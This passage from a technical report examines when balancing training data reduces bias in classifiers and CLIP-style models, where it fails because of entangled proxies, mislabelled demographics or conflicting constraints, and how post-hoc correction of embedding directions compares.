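| Digits, unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% | 0.54 |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 0.02 |
| Digits with a second clue, balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 0.09 |
| Digits with an entangled colour, balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.55 |
| Reviews, only the labels balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% | 0.54 |
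| Reviews, labels balanced against the attribute | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% | 0.06 |

Balancing worked in the simple case. A classifier trained on the model's internal features identified the colour almost every time before balancing, but only 49% of the time afterwards, no better than guessing.

### Where the conditions fail

In the test with a second clue, each image also had a green cross on the left or right, and its position was correlated with the digit. The team balanced digits against colours but not against the cross's position. The model relied on the cross, and its accuracy fell by 12 points when the cross's position was no longer informative. The cross was still slightly correlated with the colour, so the predictions still differed by colour.

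In the entangled test, the colour depended on both the attribute and the digit, and the model misclassified everything in the worst group. A small example shows how such entanglement can bias a model even when its data are balanced. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, half of each group are nurses, and the only clue in a picture is a badge that all nurses and all women wear. Two thirds of the people with a badge are nurses, so the best model gives each of them a 2/3 probability of being a nurse and gives everyone else zero. The average predicted probability is then 2/3 for women, who all wear the badge, and 1/3 for men, half of whom wear it.

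In the reviews test, causation runs the other way, from the text to the label. The model had to predict whether shoppers had rated an Amazon review as helpful, and the attribute was an artificial change to the spelling of common words such as "the". Balancing closed most of the gap, but accuracy on the training mix fell by eight points. Part of that drop is only the loss of the spelling shortcut, since the balanced model did slightly better on the even mix.

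Balancing can also do harm by creating a new correlation. Suppose half of men's reviews and half of women's are detailed. Readers find 90% of men's detailed reviews and 50% of their brief ones helpful, but only 50% of women's detailed reviews and 10% of their brief ones. To make the share of helpful reviews equal for men and women, a developer has to give less weight to men's helpful reviews and women's unhelpful ones. Detailed reviews then make up about 40% of the men's weighted total and 60% of the women's, so detail is now correlated with gender.

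Captioned images do not clearly fit either type of data, whether the type where the label influences the input or the type where the input influences the label. A person's occupation influences what a picture shows, just as the choice of digit determines the shape someone writes. But people write alt-text in response to the picture, much as shoppers respond to a review.

Balancing only the labels can also skew the mix of demographic groups. Suppose a quarter of all pictures show nurses, all of them women, and a third of the rest show women. Half of the pictures then show women, but equalising the number of pictures with and without nurses would raise that share to two thirds. A cap on each search term, like MetaCLIP's, could have a similar effect.

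### Adding a penalty to balanced data

Developers can combine balancing with regularisation, here a penalty during training for predictions that depend on the attribute. Schrouff and colleagues found that this can help or hurt:

- With the simple digits, the penalty made little difference.
- With the entangled colour, a moderate penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst group.
- With the second clue, the model apparently came to rely on the cross alone, and accuracy on the worst group fell to chance level.
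- With the reviews, a penalty on the original data made accuracy almost independent of the correlation. On balanced data, a medium penalty made it more dependent, and accuracy was lower overall.

Balancing creates a new correlation, which explains the result for reviews. If a review's detail is now correlated with its author's gender, a penalty on using gender also penalizes using detail.

These patterns can help diagnose a real dataset such as CelebA, where about half of the women but only 7% of the men have blond hair. Balancing raised accuracy on the worst group from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall 83.9%. Starting from a pretrained network barely reduced the gap in predictions, so poor internal features were probably not the main problem. Training on the original data with a penalty cut the gap from 0.243 to 0.001, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 14.6%, which shows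 that a model can score almost perfectly on a fairness measure while failing one group badly. The result resembles the test with the green cross, so the team suspects that another attribute is involved, although they found no single strong candidate.

### Pilots, cockpits and machines

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues added proxies to M4 for a similar reason. Even when gender and "pilot" are uncorrelated, the causal diagram still has a path from gender to the features that the model uses for "pilot". This path runs through machines, which cockpits resemble.

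For example, suppose 5% of the men and 5% of the women are pilots, and another 28.5% of the men and 9.5% of the women appear with other machinery. If a model cannot distinguish a cockpit from other machinery, its best estimate of the probability of "pilot" for any picture with machinery is about 21%, the share of such pictures that show pilots. It then gives "pilot" an average probability of 7% for men and 3% for women, although the true share is 5% for both. Indirect links like this may also explain some of the variation between words that counts from LAION-400M could not predict.

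Removing the correlation between gender and machines blocks this path, but the argument that balancing removes bias holds only if the list of proxies is complete. If some are missing, balancing can even increase the remaining dependence. Researchers in causal inference call this "bias amplification", a term that elsewhere means a model exaggerating the skew in its data.

A model can stay biased if two proxies offset each other and only one is balanced. For example, if machines raise men's scores for "pilot" by 4 points and smart uniforms raise women's by 3, men score 1 point higher. Balancing the data for machines but not uniforms leaves women 3 points higher.

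Subsampling to remove one skew can also create another. Suppose a dataset has 100 men, 40 with machines and another 20 with helmets, and 100 women, 20 with machines and 20 with helmets. To equalise the share of each gender shown with machines, a developer drops 25 of the men with machines, then drops 25 women at random to keep the numbers of men and women equal. Machines now appear with 20% of each gender, but helmets appear with 27% of the men and 20% of the women. Either effect could have contributed to the finding that adding 42 proxies made balancing less effective against association bias in the CLIP experiments.

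### Errors in the demographic labels

M4 balances the labels it receives, which are not always right. The 1,000 pictures from the earlier example include 120 male and 20 female engineers. If a classifier gets the gender of 10% of the men and 10% of the women wrong, it labels the engineers as follows:

| | Labelled "man" | Labelled "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 108 | 12 |
| Women | 2 | 18 |

To get equal numbers, a developer keeps all 30 engineers labelled "woman" and a random 30 of the 110 labelled "man". Only 31% of these 60 engineers are women, because 12 of those labelled "woman" are men, as are nearly all of those labelled "man".

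If the developer balances the other 860 pictures in the same way, 7.1% of each gender are engineers according to the labels. The true figures are 9.3% of the men and 4.7% of the women. Balancing has reduced the gap from 15 percentage points to about 4.5, but men are still twice as likely as women to appear as engineers.

Balancing helps the most skewed occupations least. With the same 10% error rate, an occupation with 5% women would have only 16% women after balancing. More accurate labels help a lot. An error rate of 3% would bring the share of women among the engineers to 42%. Both rates are realistic, because the classifier that Girrbach and colleagues used for LAION-400M agreed with the reference labels for 90% to 97% of people, depending on the test set.

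Almost all of the remaining skew comes from men whom the classifier labels as women. If its only mistake were the stereotypical one, labelling 10% of the female engineers as men, the selection would be almost even but would contain slightly fewer engineers than with perfect labels.

Occupation labels can be wrong too. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cite a photograph of a female astronaut that a classifier could mistake for a "housewife in an orange jumpsuit". M4 would then undercount female astronauts and drop more pictures of male ones than necessary.

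### Constraints that conflict

Even with perfect labels, some datasets may not be able to satisfy all the constraints. M4 could keep 800 of the 1,000 pictures, with all 400 women and 400 of the 600 men. Suppose the developer adds machines as a proxy, and they appear with 40 of the women and 300 of the men. M4 would then need 40 men with machines and 360 without, but the dataset has only 300 men without machines. The developer must either keep at most 667 pictures or accept some remaining correlation.

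Longer lists of proxies make such conflicts more likely. If each of the 42 proxies has one label from the image and one from the caption, as occupations do, the proxies add 84 labels. M4 then has 336 more correlations to remove, one between each new label and each of the four gender labels.

### Models that fit every example

Weighting the training examples may also have little effect if a network is large enough to fit them all. *Importance Tempering* (2022) summarises theory that, with common loss functions, such a network ends up with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends on where the closest examples lie, not on their weights. The paper proposes widening the margin around the scarce class instead.

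*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) concludes that reweighting has no effect without regularisation, which can stop a network from fitting all its training data. In its experiments, worst-group accuracy sometimes fell during long training with reweighting but was more stable with subsampling.

Subsampling can move the decision boundary because it removes examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) explains subsampling's advantage by how much a network has to memorise. A network that classifies hair colour from the hair itself must memorise the pictures where the hair is hard to see, while one that uses gender as a shortcut must memorise the exceptions, such as blond men. If exceptions are rare, the shortcut requires less memorising. Dropping pictures from the common groups removes that difference.

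On CelebA, a large network with subsampling had a 15.1% error on the worst group, compared with 25.6% for a smaller network with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Making the network larger raised the worst group's error with reweighting but lowered it with subsampling. For models too small to fit all the data, *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) recommends reweighting, because it makes better use of the examples.

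CLIP pretraining is closer to this last case, despite the size of the models, because it passes over billions of pairs only a few times. That is a good reason to expect weights to matter, but the CLIP experiments of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do not test this, because they used subsampling throughout. OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2 is better evidence, since reweighting noticeably changed what a large image generator produced. The objection that weights have little effect is more serious for fine-tuning, where a model may pass over a small balanced dataset many times.

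### Correcting a trained model's vectors

Developers can also leave the training alone and correct the model's vectors afterwards. If pictures of men and women differ along some direction $u$ of length one, subtracting that part of each vector $x$ removes the difference:

$$x'=x-(x\cdot u)\,u.$$

CLIP's image vectors encode gender along several directions. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, trained a simple classifier to predict gender from these vectors, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process. Before any removal, such a classifier was right for 94.7% of FairFace pictures. An earlier method that overwrites the 100 most informative of the 512 numbers in each vector only reduced this to 94.0%. Removing five directions reduced it to 67.7%, and removing ten reduced it to 59.3%.

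Removing ten age directions lowered a classifier's accuracy from 71% to 31% for race and from 95% to 55% for gender, so a thorough correction for one attribute can destroy other information. Removing ten gender directions hardly affected the classifier's accuracy for race or age.

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, need no labelled pictures. They have a language model write versions of a prompt for each group, such as "a photo of a male doctor", and use the differences between their vectors as the directions to correct. Their formula removes only part of the difference, to limit how much the similarity between images and captions can change. The two methods had these effects:

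| Method | Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Classification, FACET | Average gap in predictions, points | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| Lian and colleagues | Classification, FACET | Largest gap in recall, points | 49.8 | 47.5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Search, Flickr30K | Skew of top 100 results | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Lian and colleagues | Search, Flickr30K | Skew of top 1,000 results | 0.20 | 0.12 |
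| Zhao and colleagues | Image generation, neutral prompts | Average share of each job's more common gender | 83% | 79% |
| Lian and colleagues | Image generation, neutral prompts | Average share of each job's more common gender | 84% | 78% |

The corrections changed accuracy by about a point or less in classification and search. They helped most in search and did little for classification or image generation. Generated people usually look male or female even when the prompt's vector is gender-neutral, so the generator's own bias can still determine which gender appears. *BioPro* (2025) therefore removes the gender component for captions but shifts neutral prompts towards the under-represented gender for image generation.

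It is less clear whether to correct images, captions or both. Lian and colleagues got the best results by correcting both, while *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) reports that the results of correcting both fell between those of correcting images alone and captions alone.

Corrections also transfer poorly. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three earlier methods, using UTKFace as the source data, in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*. The methods reduced gender skew from 0.22 to between 0.10 and 0.16 in searches of FairFace, but only from 0.478 to about 0.46 in FACET's more varied scenes.

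One method checks whether each query needs a correction, adjusts the encoder for that query, and then resets it. It reduced the FACET figure to 0.053 but barely changed the skew for age (0.744 to 0.742). ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4%, possibly because the method uses a larger CLIP model to score the matches. The method also has to retrain the encoder briefly for every query.

Weak baselines can make these methods look better than they are. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested about a dozen methods for image classifiers, including resampling, on seven datasets. Most did not significantly outperform ordinary training with carefully chosen settings. The choice of optimiser and learning rate alone affected fairness and accuracy.

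### What each approach can reach

Anyone with access to a model's vectors can correct them for bias, even if the training data are secret or the developer never considered the attribute in question. But a correction cannot add information that the model lacks. If a model fails to recognise female mechanics because its training data contained very few, removing the gender direction will not fix that. A thorough correction also makes "mother" and "father" harder to tell apart, whereas the balanced CLIP models still recognised gender about as well as the other models.

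Correcting CLIP's final vectors also does not change the parts of a larger system that write text or draw images. Lian and colleagues leave those parts for future work, and note that their guarantee covers similarities between vectors, not accuracy on a task. Balancing the data does not change those parts either, but it changes the encoder, so every system that uses the encoder starts from less biased features. But only whoever trains the model can balance its data, and balancing covers only the groups and labels on their list.

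Nobody appears to have tested balancing and vector correction together on a CLIP-style model. Han and colleagues mention Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' work only as an alternative approach. The closest evidence comes from ordinary classifiers. On COCO, combining balanced data with a penalty left less bias amplification than either alone but greatly reduced accuracy. In Schrouff and colleagues' experiments, the result depended on the causal diagram. A direct test would train one CLIP model on balanced data and another on the original data, then apply the same correction to both.
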